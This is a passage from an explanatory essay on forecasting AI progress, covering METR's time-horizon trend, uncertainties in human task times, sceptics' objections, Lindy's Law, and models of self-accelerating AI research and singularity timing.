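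Human task times are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in these times could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

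The doubling time is unaffected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. If all horizons were 2.3 times too long, a 27-hour horizon would really be 12 hours, and the trend would reach any given length only about four months later. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For instance, METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter and recent growth look slower than they really were. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

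Estimated time horizons vary with the tasks used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to unusual machine-learning problems and puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at 38 hours, three times METR's estimate, but finds a doubling time of about five months.

### Where the sceptics have a case

A sceptic can accept the trend and still doubt that it describes AI in general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises and is much easier when a computer can check the answer. Epoch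 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. Employees' requests are vaguer than test tasks, and four months is a short record, but anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI will do a month of ordinary work still has to explain a gap of that size. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half if the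 gap stays constant, and longer if it keeps widening.

The blog post on exponentials suggests that METR's trend may only show that developers let AI run for longer. METR bases the horizon on how long tasks take humans, regardless of how long the AI takes, so longer runs do not lengthen it by themselves. But they may well help a model succeed, in which case part of the trend reflects growing spending on each attempt. That spending cannot rise tenfold a year for long.

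*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a slowdown for a similar reason. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. As in the reasoning curve of Ge and colleagues, a new method gives a rapid gain that cannot last, but the post predicts slower growth with no ceiling. METR's November figure was still tenfold a year, though the predicted slowdown could come as late as the end of 2027. One advantage of the prediction is that computing budgets can be checked separately from the trend.

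### A slowdown without a date

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put Ge and colleagues first in a list of forecasters who said too early that a trend was leveling off, ahead of the solar forecasters and of UN demographers who kept expecting falling birth rates to flatten. He argued in May 2026 that every exponential eventually levels off, but that this is no reason to expect it to happen at the moment someone happens to be looking. For anyone who cannot model what drives a trend, he offers the rule that it will last about as long again as it already has, which he calls Lindy's Law.

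The rule rests on one assumption, which is that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the trend is a years old. It will end within the next x years only if the share already passed is more than a/(a + x), and the chance of that is

1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so a is 7, and the chance that the era ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. He illustrates the idea with a geyser whose sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago. By the formula, the chance of an eruption within an hour is 60/70, or 86%.

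The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for AI, which would lower the chance of the trend ending within two years to 18%. But the faster growth since 2024 was only about two years old when he wrote, so the rule gives it about a 50% chance of ending within two years. METR's data give no reason to prefer one start date to another. Forecasters who worry about a slowdown usually mean the faster trend, so the rule is far less reassuring for them.

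Alexander also makes a slip when he says that a trend will continue on average for as long as it already has, because seven years is the median. For a trend that has lasted a years, the chance of it lasting more than x further years is a/(a + x), which shrinks so slowly as x grows that the average is infinite. An infinite average is a sign that the rule is a statement of ignorance, and Alexander presents it as one.

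People began asking about the end of AI growth once it had become famous and expensive, not at a random moment as the rule assumes. The expense is also one of the things that could end the growth. The rule covers any change in the trend, including faster growth. Alexander's main point does not depend on the rule. Ge and colleagues had to justify expecting the bend in 2025 or 2026, and their justification, that reasoning would soon be exhausted as a source of growth, was a guess that the curve could not support.

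### Growth that feeds on itself

A doubling time that has fallen from seven months to under four also suggests the opposite of a plateau. If AI does some of the research that improves AI, growth could be faster than exponential. In the version of Jones's model where ideas get harder to find, knowledge A grows at a rate proportional to N^λ A^(−β), where N is the number of researchers. If the researchers are AI programs running on a fixed amount of computing, and A measures how efficiently they run, then N rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

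A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as ideas run out. If λ is larger, growth speeds up and reaches infinity at a finite date, as population does in von Foerster's model.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 from earlier work as an illustration. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. This explosion requires λ to exceed β. Ord follows the usual assumption that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same β, the growth rate would fall very slowly. The two constants were estimated jointly, so changing only one is a crude check, but it shows that a small change in λ can remove the explosion.

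Ord's own objection is that the equation treats the feedback as instantaneous. In practice an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work, and each round takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds add up to a finite time
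- capability grows past every level as the rounds continue

If every round of improvement takes six months, 20 rounds fit into ten years, and capability after ten years is finite however large each improvement is. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the first thousand rounds take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4. The total time grows without limit, so there is still no singularity. But if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability passes every level in that time even if each round adds only the same small amount.

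A shrinking doubling time is weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If each round of improvement takes a year and successive rounds bring one doubling, then two, then four, and so on, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six to three and continues towards zero, but capability is still finite at every date. Training runs and chip factories probably set a minimum time for each round. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth, if it comes, would usually have no singularity, and Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay prevents one in their model.

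Ord does not expect growth to become infinite. He points out that explosive growth may be the early part of an S-curve, as exponential growth often is, and that the model could still describe a rise over many orders of magnitude before the ceiling mattered. Forecasts of an explosion and of an eventual plateau can therefore both be right.

Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating growth from an ordinary exponential. In their model improvements arrive at random, and under acceleration each one makes the next arrive sooner. If ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate per improvement, the number of improvements an observer must see is about

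(12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. The table applies this formula to the illustrative constants above, with growth that starts at a doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in capability by then | Average time taken | Average time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 16.7 months |
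| 5% | 45 | 9-fold | 9.7 months | 16.8 months |
| 100% | 8 | 256-fold | 16.8 months | 19.0 months |

With many small improvements, the observer knows after about 40% of the time has passed, but if each improvement is a doubling, the observer knows only after almost 90%. The formula also assumes that the observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement as it happens, so real observers would need longer. METR's public chart has only a few leading models a year, often far apart in ability, so it is much closer to the doubling case than to the case of many small improvements. Li and colleagues stress that none of these dates is a forecast of AI development.

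Even an observer who was sure the explosion was coming could not predict its date precisely. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left is 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. At a doubling time of four months, that range is 9 to 28 months. As growth speeds up, the range covers fewer months, but it never narrows relative to the time left.

One way to learn more is to study the research itself instead of the models it produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's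 help with research.

If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, the result is only a steeper exponential, while in a feedback loop the pace would keep rising. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a single jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Outsiders can hardly check his argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.
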